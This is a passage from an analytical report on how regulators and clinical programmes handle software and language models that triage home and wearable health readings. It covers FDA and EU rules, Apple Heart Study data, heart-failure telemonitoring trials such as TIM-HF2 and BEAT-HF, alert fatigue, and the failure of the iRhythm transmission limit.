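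The new policy covers sensors that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart-rate variability without piercing the skin. The product must serve wellness purposes only, and must not replace an authorised device or prompt any specific clinical action. If it shows values that look like clinical ones, they must be validated, though the manufacturer's own testing may be enough. A glucose sensor with microneedles pierces the skin, so it doesn't qualify even if its maker tells people with diabetes not to use it. A portable oxygen monitor for hikers qualifies, but the same monitor sold for monitoring a heart-failure patient would be a medical device.

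Under these conditions, a competing wrist device may display "150/95" without FDA clearance if it makes no reference to hypertension. Apple's hypertension notification needed clearance because it names a disease, even though it never shows a blood-pressure value. Someone who knows what 150/95 means would therefore get more medical information from the device that the FDA hasn't reviewed.

The FDA lets a wellness product notify its user that evaluation by a health-care professional may be helpful. But the notification must not name a condition, describe the reading as abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment, and the product must not provide ongoing alerts for managing a disease. A manufacturer can check every sentence of a prewritten message against this list, but it's much harder to check a language model that answers questions. A user who receives the notification will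 naturally ask why, and a truthful answer would often be "because this may be high blood pressure". The FDA judges a wellness product by its functions and user interface as well as its advertising, so one such answer might undermine the manufacturer's case that the product is only for wellness.

The law leaves more room for lifestyle coaching. The FDA allows claims that a product promotes healthy choices which may help people live well with a chronic disease, if the link between the two is generally accepted. Its examples include an app that tracks calories and helps the user manage a healthy eating plan, with the claim that healthy weight and diet may help in living well with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. A coach that keeps to such subjects can avoid device regulation entirely, but not if it comments on a dose of medicine. This is probably one reason companies offer language models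 to the public as coaches. The boundaries are not perfectly clear, because elsewhere in the document the FDA rules out references to specific diseases. That passage follows the conditions for sensors but refers simply to "products", and an app that combines a sensor with a diabetes coach could fall under either part.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Neither of the January documents focuses specifically on AI. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI models produce new text or images, and they include language models. The FDA presents the paper only as a basis for discussion. It changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

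*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes rating risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, with four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a professional supervising, and fully autonomous. The second is the harm that could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. The second scale matters because explaining can also be risky, although it is ordinarily considered safe and only deciding is considered risky. A model that explains a weight reading to a patient is non-directive. But if it tells a man with heart failure that gaining two kilograms in three days is a normal fluctuation, he may not call anyone, and the consequences could be as bad as those of a missed alert.

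The FDA is considering a way of testing such software that is modelled on how doctors qualify. The first part is benchmarking, in which the model is given standard sets of test questions or cases. The second is clinical confirmation, for which a manufacturer might run the model on past patients' data, have clinicians judge its answers, use actors trained to play patients, or run it alongside normal care without anyone acting on its output. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, notes that the agency has suggested this trade-off for other devices and then been reluctant to adopt it.

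She also points out that the FDA acknowledges that generative AI gives varied outputs, but does not discuss how to write the specification for a product whose acceptable answers can't all be listed beforehand. Device makers normally specify what a product must do and derive the pass mark for its tests from that specification. She argues that the question of how to write the specification should come before those about risk and testing.

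Many manufacturers will build on a language model that another company trained and may update at any time. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would hold the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device. The agency also proposes letting model developers voluntarily file information about their models with it, which device makers could cite in their own applications with the developer's permission. These filings might help with the missing information about training data, but only if developers choose to include it.

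The law firm Covington points out that the paper does not settle which generative functions are devices, or how its risk scales correspond to the three existing device classes. The FDA also leaves open which agents are devices, and asks whether agents need extra oversight. An agent that grades home readings, like the one Kim and colleagues tested, would probably count as a device under the January guidance because it supports urgent decisions.

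The comment period closed on 19 October. Patients, providers and manufacturers had sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Rules may still be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but didn't issue its main guidance documents until years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products, and it may do the same for language models.

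### Determinism as a legal test in drug manufacturing

European regulators have proposed a much blunter rule for factories that make medicines. These factories must follow good manufacturing practice, a set of requirements that inspectors enforce. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft of a new part, Annex 22, which covers artificial intelligence. The draft concerns models that learn from data and that manufacturers use in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example is a model that inspects photographs of filled vials and rejects the cracked ones.

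For such uses, the draft allows only static (locked) models with deterministic output. It explicitly excludes generative AI and language models from critical applications. A manufacturer could still use a language model for non-critical work, such as drafting a training document, if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

A deterministic model appeals to a factory inspector for the same reason it appeals to an auditor of IDx-DR. Rerunning it in June shows what it decided about a faulty batch in March. A language model might give a different answer when rerun, and nobody could then be sure whether the factory had described the original answer correctly.

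The draft would exclude a language model even if it passed the determinism test. A locked model might give identical outputs every time if the random draw were switched off and the computing environment were controlled tightly enough. Repeatability therefore can't be the whole justification for the ban. The better arguments are that a language model accepts almost any input, so testers can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and that its errors are harder to predict than those of a model with one narrow task.

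Determinism also doesn't make the vial inspector accurate. The factory takes a new photograph of each vial, in slightly different light, so in normal operation the model never receives exactly the same input twice. The rest of the draft addresses these problems directly. The manufacturer must test the model on data that played no part in training, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Where the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided", the same third output that IDx-DR gives for a poor photograph. These provisions would be useful for a language model too, and the annex could conceivably rely on them instead of the categorical ban.

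An outright ban has the practical advantage that an inspector can apply it without judging a validation study. Excluding language models also loses little in a factory, where checking vials is a narrow job that a small classifier can do well. A ban would lose more in a clinic, where a nurse deciding about a patient needs the free-text notes, which small classifiers and thresholds mostly can't use.

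### Rules about who must decide

The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, classifies systems mainly by their use. It treats many medical uses as high-risk, including emergency triage of patients, and requires the providers of such systems to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It doesn't ban language models from these uses or require deterministic output. The duties are not yet in force, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

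Some American states have instead reserved particular decisions for licensed people. Illinois did so for psychotherapy in August 2025. Under its law, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. AI also may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, even if a therapist reads every message afterwards. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to help with records, but need the client's written consent if they record or transcribe the session.

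California's law on health insurance, in force since January 2025, covers only an insurer's decisions to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make these decisions. Software may help process the request but may not refuse it. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the public insurance programme for older Americans, similarly require a physician or other appropriate professional to review such a denial before the plan issues it.

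The California rule deliberately lets an insurer's software approve a scan without human review but not deny one, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong denial can deprive the patient of treatment. The treatment threshold follows the same reasoning, with a different harm attached to each kind of error. A similar rule for home monitoring could let software escalate a reading alone but let only a clinician dismiss one. That would take a lot of clinicians' time, because most readings need no action and clinicians would have to review all of them.

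The effect of requiring a person to make the final decision also depends on how carefully that person decides. A physician who accepts every denial the software suggests might satisfy the law's wording without exercising any judgment, and the insurer's records would look much the same as if the physician had reviewed each case carefully. Utah, by contrast, has a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions.

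### What each rule regulates

These laws look alike from a distance, since all of them limit what software may decide. They differ in what triggers the limit, and in whether a company could escape it by replacing a language model with a written rule:

| Law or policy | What the limit depends on | Would a written rule face the same limit? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support exemption | The data, the user, the urgency and whether the user can review the basis | Yes |
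| FDA wellness policy | The product's claims, functions and risk | Yes |
| Draft Annex 22 | The technology, once the use is critical | No |
| EU AI Act | The stakes of the use | No, if people alone defined the rules |
| Illinois therapy law | Whether a licensed professional conducts the therapy | Probably not, since it concerns AI |
| California coverage law | Who makes the decision to deny care | Yes |

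If the 72-year-old with heart failure lives in the United States, only the first row of the table matters much for him. A language model that summarised his record for a nurse and showed her where each fact came from might stay outside device regulation if it left her to interpret the weight trend. A model that graded his reading as urgent would be a device, and so would an app that told him to take an extra diuretic. Replacing the model with a fixed rule, such as "alert if he gains 2 kg in 3 days", would not change any of these answers.

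American device law does not require a monitoring company to choose fixed rules over a language model. It may favour rules in practice, because a device maker has to show the FDA that its product works. A company can specify exactly what a weight rule should do and test it on both sides of the threshold in an afternoon, though proving that the alerts help patients takes much longer. The FDA is still asking how a language model that grades the same readings should be tested.

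## How are wearable signals sorted before a clinician acts?

A company can test a weight rule quickly because the rule covers only one step of the sorting. Before it runs, the patient has to stand on the scale, and the scale has to send a believable number. Afterwards somebody has to judge how serious the alert is, reach the patient and change his care. Split more finely than before, the path from reading to reply has about nine steps in a typical monitoring programme:

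| Step | Who or what usually decides | What a mistake does later |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Patient and device | A day without data passes for a day without trouble |
| Signal-quality check | Device software | Noise passes for illness, or good readings go to waste |
| Detection | Written rule or locked model | No later step can recover a missed case |
| Persistence rule | Written rule | Short episodes vanish, or single odd readings become alerts |
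| Added context | Nurse, and lately language models | The cause, such as skipped pills, stays unknown |
| Severity level | Nurse or written rule | An urgent case joins a slow queue |
| Response deadline | Whoever runs the programme | A correct alert gets an answer too late |
| Clinician's action | Physician, or nurse under a protocol | The patient gets the wrong treatment or none |
| Recorded outcome | Clinic staff or researchers | Nobody can tell which threshold to change |

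People at the end of this sequence can correct only some of the mistakes made at the start. A nurse can dismiss a false alert, but she has no list of patients whose readings never triggered an alert.

Data capture is a common weak point. Tegegne (2026), in *Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring of Chronic Diseases*, reviewed 61 studies that included 74 uses of wearables. In 26 of those uses, the device was a consumer wellness product without medical certification, and only nine of the studies had reached clinical validation or measured patients' outcomes. Patients also stop measuring. The American trial Tele-HF asked people with heart failure to phone in their weight and symptoms every day, and adherence had fallen to 55% by the end of six months, according to Black, Romano and colleagues (2014) in *A remote monitoring and telephone nurse coaching intervention to reduce readmissions*. Software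 that treats missing data as a sign that the patient is well will overlook patients who feel too ill to weigh themselves. In BEAT-HF, the later trial that Black and colleagues designed, a nurse telephoned anyone who stopped sending data.

### From pulse samples to one alert

The Apple Watch's irregular-rhythm notification is a well-documented example of the next three steps. It checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular beating of the heart's upper chambers that often comes and goes without symptoms. The condition raises the risk of stroke about fivefold (Turakhia, Desai and colleagues, 2019, *Rationale and design of a large-scale, app-based study to identify cardiac arrhythmias*).

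Apple (2020) describes the procedure in *Using Apple Watch for Arrhythmia Detection*. As with the hypertension notification, the watch samples the pulse for about a minute every few hours while the wearer is still, but here it measures the time between beats. The stillness requirement serves as the signal-quality check, so someone who is always moving gets few samples. An algorithm then classifies each sample as irregular or not. An irregular sample makes the watch sample more often, up to once every 15 minutes, but doesn't produce an alert by itself. The wearer gets a notification if five out of six consecutive samples within 48 hours are irregular. If two samples are regular before that happens, the count starts again.

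Suppose that, after the first irregular sample, each later sample is irregular with probability p, independently of the others. Under this persistence rule, an alert requires four more irregular samples before the second regular one. Either the next four samples are all irregular, with probability p⁴, or exactly one regular sample comes before the fourth additional irregular one, with probability 4p⁴(1 − p). The total probability of an alert is therefore p⁴(5 − 4p).

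| Invented wearer | p | Chance that one irregular sample leads to an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with occasional sensor errors | 2% | Less than one in a million |
| Frequent harmless extra heartbeats | 50% | 19% |
| Continuous atrial fibrillation | 90% | 92% |

The rule removes almost all random errors and loses little sensitivity when the fibrillation is continuous. It is much weaker against repeated errors, such as those caused by extra heartbeats, which turn up in sample after sample. It also misses short episodes, because five samples at least 15 minutes apart take at least an hour, and a 40-minute episode will usually end before the count is complete.

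Manufacturers make this trade-off differently. Fitbit's watches monitor more continuously and require at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*.

### The Apple Heart Study

Apple paid for a study of its notification that began enrolling people in November 2017. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*. They recruited 419,297 people who said they did not have atrial fibrillation and followed them for a median of 117 days. Only 2,161 (0.52%) got a notification. The researchers mailed notified participants an adhesive patch that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, for up to a week. Of the 450 participants with usable recordings, 34% had atrial fibrillation on the recording.

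Perez and colleagues also report a much higher figure. When participants' pulses met the notification rule again while they were wearing the patch, 84% of those repeat notifications coincided with atrial fibrillation on the ECG. As estimates of the positive predictive value of a first alert, 34% is probably too low and 84% is probably too high. Participants put the patch on an average of 13 days after their first notification, so a clean recording doesn't prove that the alert was false. The 84% comes only from people who triggered the rule again, and they are likely to have more fibrillation than people who trigger it once.

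The same patches allow a check on the persistence rule. A single irregular pulse sample coincided with atrial fibrillation 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the full notification. The rule therefore helps, but far less than it would if the errors were random. Apple's own analysis of a subset suggests that the errors mostly come from other rhythm disturbances that also make the pulse irregular. Of 57 people who met the rule again while wearing a patch, 45 had atrial fibrillation at the time, and 11 of the other 12 had another clinically relevant rhythm disturbance.

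Some of those other disturbances matter. Medicom (2020) reports that the patches detected runs of ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) lasting more than eight beats in 11 people, and a high-grade block in the heart's electrical wiring in three. A scoring system that counts an alert as correct only if it finds fibrillation would class the alerts that led to these findings as mistakes.

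The study provides much less evidence about missed cases. MedTech Dive reports that 3,070 of the 293,015 people who got no notification and completed the final survey said they had since been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, as did 404 of 929 notified people. By that count, nearly nine in ten new diagnoses were in people who got no alert. The figure is rough because participants reported their own diagnoses and some may have stopped wearing the watch. The investigators also did not design the study to measure sensitivity. Still, as with the hypertension notification, the lack of an alert offers little reassurance that someone doesn't have the condition.

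A later study of Fitbit's stricter rule, which also enrolled more than 400,000 people, found a lower rate of false alarms. Of the 225 people who had a second alert while wearing a patch, 221 were in atrial fibrillation at the time. But the patch recorded fibrillation at some point in 32% of the people who wore one, almost the same share as in Apple's study. This may be because intermittent fibrillation is hard to catch a week or two after an alert, whichever watch raised it.

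### From the alert to a physician

Turakhia and colleagues describe what happened after a notification on the wrist in the Apple study. The app asked the participant to start a video visit with a study physician within 30 days. The physician took a history and sent anyone with chest pain, shortness of breath or fainting to urgent care. Most of the others became candidates for the patch. When a patch came back, a technician first checked for dangerous rhythms, and finding one led to an immediate phone call. A panel of clinicians read the rest, and the participant had a second video visit to hear the result.

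The study physicians prescribed nothing and referred participants to their own doctors, who could consider a blood thinner. These drugs cut the relative risk of stroke by 49% to 74% in people with atrial fibrillation, but they can also cause serious bleeding. In the treatment threshold, H is tiny for wearing a patch for a week and much larger for taking a blood thinner, so a pulse alert can justify the patch but not the drug. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (2025) repeats the package insert's instruction that neither users nor professionals should diagnose or treat based on the notification alone.

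Most notified participants did not complete the follow-up process, a problem that a better sensor would not have solved. Only 450 of them, about a fifth, provided usable patches. Of the 1,376 who returned a survey after 90 days, 57% had contacted a health-care provider outside the study.

Alerts can also cause anxiety in people who turn out to be well. In a Michigan study, *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure*, 86 participants with no known fibrillation reported an irregular-rhythm alert, mostly from a blood-pressure cuff rather than a watch. Five had atrial fibrillation. Of the 76 the researchers could reach, 26 described mild anxiety about the alerts and six moderate.

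### Three trials in heart failure

For healthy watch wearers, a delay of two weeks between alert and ECG is tolerable. Patients with heart failure can't wait that long, and the later steps matter more. Three large trials organised them differently:

| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured at home | Weight and symptoms, keyed into a telephone | Weight, blood pressure, heart rate, symptoms | Several vital signs, sent daily |
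| Who responded | Clinic staff | Nurses in a call centre | Physicians and nurses in a telemedical centre |
| How fast | No set response to a given signal | Nurses checked the data daily | Round the clock |
| Authority over treatment | Left to the clinic | Nurses alerted the patient's physician | Centre could change medication |
| Result, against usual care | Readmitted or dead within 180 days: 52.3% against 51.5% | Readmitted within 180 days: 50.8% against 49.2% | Days lost in a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular admission: 17.8 against 24.2 |

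*Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure* reports the American results, and neither difference favours monitoring. Tele-HF enrolled 1,653 patients. Its investigators had earlier cut readmissions in a small study that relied on nurses. Black and colleagues had planned to include a copy of the Tele-HF system in BEAT-HF, but when Tele-HF's automated calls failed, they combined monitoring with nurse coaching instead.

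Their rules build some context into the threshold. For a patient with symptoms, a nurse sent the physician an urgent alert if systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) was below 90 or above 160. Without symptoms, the limits were 80 and 170. Weight gain counted only if the patient had symptoms and had gained more than 3 pounds in a day or 6 pounds in a week. Physicians could change the limits for their own patients. The nurse phoned the patient to investigate and could send him to an emergency room, but any other action was up to the patient or his physician.

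The TIM-HF2 trial ran in Germany from 2013 to 2018. Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues (2024) describe it in their review *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, whose co-authors include Friedrich Koehler, who led the trial's predecessor. The death rate was 7.9 per 100 patients per year with telemonitoring and 11.3 without it. The hazard ratio was 0.70 (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), or roughly 30% fewer deaths.

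### Did the organised response save lives?

A common explanation for the difference is that TIM-HF2 had staff who could act. Kim and colleagues, whose company is developing an AI agent for the same job, argue that the volume of data overwhelmed clinicians in the earlier trials. *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure* also credits constant staffing, an agreed response plan and rapid changes in treatment.

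There is decent evidence that the results of monitoring depend partly on how clinicians respond to alerts. BEAT-HF used home devices similar to those in earlier trials, so the equipment alone is unlikely to explain why the trial failed. The German trial OptiLink-HF used implanted devices that detect fluid in the chest, and physicians had two working days to answer an alert. According to Spethmann and colleagues, 24% of the alarms never reached a physician, and physicians responded inappropriately in 40% of cases, most often by not giving the treatment the patient needed. The trial found no benefit overall, though a later analysis suggested a benefit where staff had handled alerts properly. That analysis is weaker evidence than the trial, because clinics that answer alerts promptly may also look after their patients better in other ways.

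The main difficulty is that the earlier trial, TIM-HF, had the same kind of centre as TIM-HF2, with specialists on duty day and night, but showed no measurable benefit. There were 8.4 deaths per 100 patients per year, against 8.7 with usual care. Poor adherence doesn't explain this, since 81% of the monitored patients made at least 70% of their daily transmissions. So an organised response can't be enough on its own.

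The two trials differed mainly in their patients. A later analysis of TIM-HF had suggested which people might benefit, and TIM-HF2 accepted only people who had been in hospital with heart failure in the previous 12 months. TIM-HF's patients were stable and already well treated. *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* reports that 93% of them took a beta-blocker and 95% a drug of another standard class. A centre that monitors such patients has fewer deteriorations to catch. But patient selection isn't sufficient either. BEAT-HF recruited people while they were in hospital with heart failure, and half were readmitted within six months, yet monitoring made no difference.

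The sensors may matter more than the popular explanation implies. The BEAT-HF investigators suspected that weight and symptoms may not give adequate warning. In an American trial called CHAMPION, all 550 patients received an implant that measures pressure in the artery to the lungs, which reflects fluid build-up better than weight does. Physicians used the readings to guide treatment in only one group, which had 39% fewer heart-failure admissions than the other. The implant was of little use unless physicians acted on its readings, but those who did had a better signal than weight.

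Extra contact could also help in ways unrelated to alerts. *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care* lists better adherence by patients and closer attention to guidelines by professionals as likely mechanisms, alongside earlier detection. In another German programme, nurses phoned patients to discuss measurements the patients had taken themselves. Nothing was transmitted automatically, and a long follow-up found lower mortality.

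TIM-HF2's main result may also be partly due to chance, since it only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.046). Patients and staff knew who was being monitored, which can influence decisions about admission but is unlikely to affect a count of deaths. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* reports that a more recent German telemedicine network found no reduction in mortality over 33 months. The same article notes that TIM-HF2's benefits were no longer detectable a year after the monitoring stopped. This doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because the sensors and the response stopped together.

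Reviews of the whole field differ in emphasis. *Digital Health Strategies in Heart Failure* (2026) pools 16 trials and finds 18% lower mortality. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* (2025) covers 32 trials and calls the effects on mortality inconsistent. Averages over such different programmes can't show which step produced any benefit.

The response was probably necessary for TIM-HF2's result, but it worked only because the patients were likely to deteriorate soon. A proper test would give every patient the same sensors and alert rules, and randomise only who answers and how quickly. None of the three trials in the table did that.

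Germany now pays for a looser version of the telemonitoring that TIM-HF2 tested. Under the rules that Spethmann and colleagues describe, a telemonitoring centre must review data at least five days a week, or daily for severely ill patients. It must process alerts within 24 hours and tell the patient's physician about any need for action within 48 hours. If the benefit in the trial depended on round-the-clock cover, some of that benefit may be lost in routine care.

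### A language model that asks the questions

Collecting context by telephone takes a lot of nurses' time, so developers are trying to have language models do it. The agent that Kim and colleagues tested looks for context in the medical record. In *VitalDiagnosis*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose asking the patient instead.

The system first uses a small language model to turn raw signals from a wearable into a short description. It then uses written thresholds and a model's inference to determine whether something is wrong and how risky it is. If something is wrong, a larger model asks the patient a few questions about symptoms and possible causes until it has enough information, then drafts a provisional assessment with next steps. The developers adapted this larger model using simulated and rewritten cases annotated by clinicians. The patient gets guidance in plain terms, and the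 clinician gets a summary of the event. Separately, the system periodically checks whether patients are keeping to their routine care.

A model helps detect the signals as well as asking the questions, so the trigger isn't a fixed rule that a clinician can read. Clinicians must explicitly review high-risk proposals, but they may confirm low-risk ones retrospectively. Because the system grades the risk, wrongly grading a proposal as low-risk also removes the review that might have caught the error. A patient whose breathlessness was graded as low-risk could be following the system's advice before anyone had read it.

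In the last step, the system stores confirmed facts about each patient and, unusually, uses stable patterns in them to update some of its own parameters. The model is therefore not locked, which makes its past decisions harder to audit.

Xue and colleagues say that pilot studies with medical institutions are under way, but they report no results. It is not yet known whether the questions improve triage or whether patients answer them honestly.

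### The 72-year-old on a Friday

Suppose the man with heart failure takes his readings on a Friday morning. He is 2 kg heavier than three days ago, and his oxygen saturation is 91%. Cold fingers can produce a falsely low oxygen reading, so a good quality check would have him warm his hands and repeat it. A second reading of 95% would rightly clear the oxygen alert, but suppose it is 91% again. His weight needs less checking because it rose evenly over the three days, whereas moving the scale would probably have caused one sudden jump.

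Detection depends on the programme. BEAT-HF did not measure oxygen. He gained about 4.4 pounds in the week and 1.5 pounds a day, below both of that trial's limits, so his weight would not have triggered an urgent alert even with symptoms. His answer to a question might have triggered one, because BEAT-HF asked about sleeping propped up on extra pillows, which he did on Thursday night. But the trial alternated two sets of questions daily to spare patients the repetition. If Friday was the day for the other set, the device would have asked about new swelling, dizziness and breathlessness during the past day, and he might truthfully have answered no to all three.

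A nurse, or a language model like VitalDiagnosis, could ask about the pillows on any day. He might also have left his diuretic at his daughter's house on Tuesday, which would change the likely remedy as well as the urgency. A clinician might restart the diuretic before adding another drug.

Suppose everyone involved so far has done their job well and his case is graded urgent, with contact due within 24 hours. At a centre like TIM-HF2's, a physician could speak to him that evening and adjust his diuretic. A BEAT-HF nurse would phone him and then his own doctor, whose practice might be closing for the weekend. Under OptiLink-HF's limit of two working days, a reply on Tuesday would still be on time.

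By Wednesday, back on his tablets, he has lost the 2 kg. If the programme judges alerts only by hospital admissions, it will count this one as a false alarm, which gives whoever next adjusts the thresholds a reason to make them less sensitive. If the nurse also records the missed tablets and the restarted drug, the alert is evidence for keeping the thresholds as they are.

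## Where do fixed rules fail, and does a language-model agent do better?

That patient gained weight because of a bottle of tablets at his daughter's house, which no weight threshold could have detected. Fixed rules often fail because they lack information like this. They can also produce more alerts than anyone can read, and a limit elsewhere in the system can stop the alerts from arriving. Kim and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent would do better on readings from patients' homes. The agent raised far fewer false alarms than a set of fixed rules but missed more of the cases that clinicians wanted to act on.

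### Thresholds without context

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from hospitals and clinics, whose software logs how doctors respond to each alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, and doctors dismissed it without following its recommendation 742 times (59.6%). In 650 of those cases, they selected as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are all ways of getting information that the rule didn't use. Some doctors also commented that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug.

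Sometimes the context a rule lacks is what the patient has taken before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers for people whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode it 60% of the time when the patient's record listed an earlier painkiller of this type, and 4% of the time otherwise. Override rates also ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, probably because rheumatologists see many patients who have used these drugs for years.

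In other cases the information is in the record, but the rule doesn't use it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for allergy alerts about drugs that the patient tolerates, according to the same record. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts hospital nurses to request a suicide assessment. The alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's problem list rather than on the reason for admission, so an old diagnosis could trigger it for a patient who came in with a broken hip.

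Faults like these are fairly easy to repair, because someone can read the rule and add the missing condition. But each repair covers only the context someone thought of, and every added condition makes the rule harder to read.

### Alert fatigue

When most alerts don't matter, people start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system whose inpatient staff got 53,106 pop-up alerts a month. The alerts took about 71 hours of staff time, an average of roughly five seconds each, which is hardly long enough to reconsider a prescription. In other research cited there, staff ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

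In a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 55% admitted dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed two types of alert that together had appeared about 13,000 times a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, so those alerts had probably influenced very few decisions.

Override rates range from 37% for the painkiller warning to above 90% for some other medication alerts, but they are a poor measure of alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified clinical decision. A doctor who overrides a blood-pressure alert to repeat the measurement is paying attention to it. To measure the harm from fatigue, researchers would need to know how often staff dismissed an alert that turned out to matter.

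Monitoring devices add to the load. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by hospital patients, and 30 of the studies found mostly negative effects. In some, nurses ignored alarms or switched them off. Kim and colleagues report that in Tele-HF, one of the failed heart-failure trials, the average patient monitored at home generated 35 alerts in six months that required staff to contact the patient. For a nurse with 100 such patients, that would be about 19 a day.

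### When illness becomes the baseline

Comparing each patient with their own past readings is an obvious way to cut the number of alerts. Kim and colleagues tested one such system, which they call the adaptive baseline. It measures how far a new reading is from the patient's average over the past 30 days, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the patient's readings usually vary. The system labels a reading "monitor" if it is more than two standard deviations from the average, "urgent" if more than three and "emergency" if more than four. It also checks for unusually large changes since the last reading and for several unusual readings in a row.

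This would work well for the 72-year-old with heart failure. If his weight normally fluctuates by about half a kilogram, a gain of 2 kg in three days puts it about 3.5 standard deviations above his average, so the system would grade him urgent.

But if he gained the same 2 kg evenly over 30 days, he would get no alert. His average would rise with his weight and the spread of his readings would widen, so today's weight would be less than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Even a perfectly steady rise over the whole 30 days, however steep, would put the latest reading at most about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The check on the latest change wouldn't trigger an alert either, because he would be gaining only about 70 grams a day, much less than his normal fluctuation.

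Long-standing illness has the same effect. Suppose a woman's systolic pressure has averaged 185 for a month, with a standard deviation of 12. Against that average, the system would not grade a reading urgent until it exceeded 221, and it would grade a reading of 205 "not an issue". The system also needs at least ten earlier readings and returns "not an issue" until it has them. If a patient goes home from hospital with a new scale and uses it daily, the system would therefore return "not an issue" for the first ten days, whatever the scale showed.

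The system flagged only 19 of the 104 readings that clinicians thought needed action within 24 hours. Of the 24 readings they considered emergencies, it graded 11 "not an issue". Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the system treating chronically abnormal values as normal, and the requirement for ten earlier readings may have contributed. Adding absolute limits, such as an alert for any systolic pressure above 200, could prevent the worst of these errors.

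### A limit on transmissions

A good detection rule is useless if its alerts don't reach anyone. FDA's warning letter *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023) concerns the Zio AT, an adhesive patch that records a patient's ECG and sends suspected rhythm disturbances to a monitoring centre. Its manufacturer, iRhythm, had limited each patch to 100 patient-triggered and 500 automatic transmissions. According to FDA's recall entry for the device's manuals, a patch that reached either limit sent no more transmissions of that type.

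The instructions for doctors didn't include the limits. A small alert appeared on the report when a patch was near or at a limit, but nothing explained what the alert meant or what the doctor should do. Patients received no information about it.

iRhythm expected patches to reach a limit only rarely, but customers had been complaining since at least 2019, and the inspectors found that it happened more often than expected. Those complaints revealed two deaths, as well as significant rhythm disturbances that had not been reported to physicians. The letter does not establish that the limit caused the deaths. It does describe three complaints in which a patch reached its limit before a significant disturbance, so the doctor learned of the event only from the final report, after the patient had finished wearing the patch.

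The patch's limit of 500 automatic transmissions was most likely to affect patients with frequent rhythm disturbances, because they would reach it soonest. When the transmissions stopped, it would have looked to their doctors much as if the patient had improved.

The letter describes a second gap of the same kind, in which the system collected a patient's ECG but nobody could read it because the patient's registration was incomplete. iRhythm had known about this since 2017, and the inspectors confirmed 39 examples. The company maintained that the transmission limit was a design limitation rather than a fault, but the FDA replied that the limit became a fault when patches reached it more often than intended.

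A language-model agent would not have solved either problem, because it grades only the readings it receives. A simpler remedy is to add another rule that alerts staff when a patient's data stop arriving.

### Epic's sepsis model

Locked models can fail when a hospital uses them on patients unlike those in the training data. The best-known example is a model that Epic Systems released in 2018 to score patients' risk of sepsis. It was a statistical formula with fixed coefficients, and Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's electronic records, and hundreds adopted the model.

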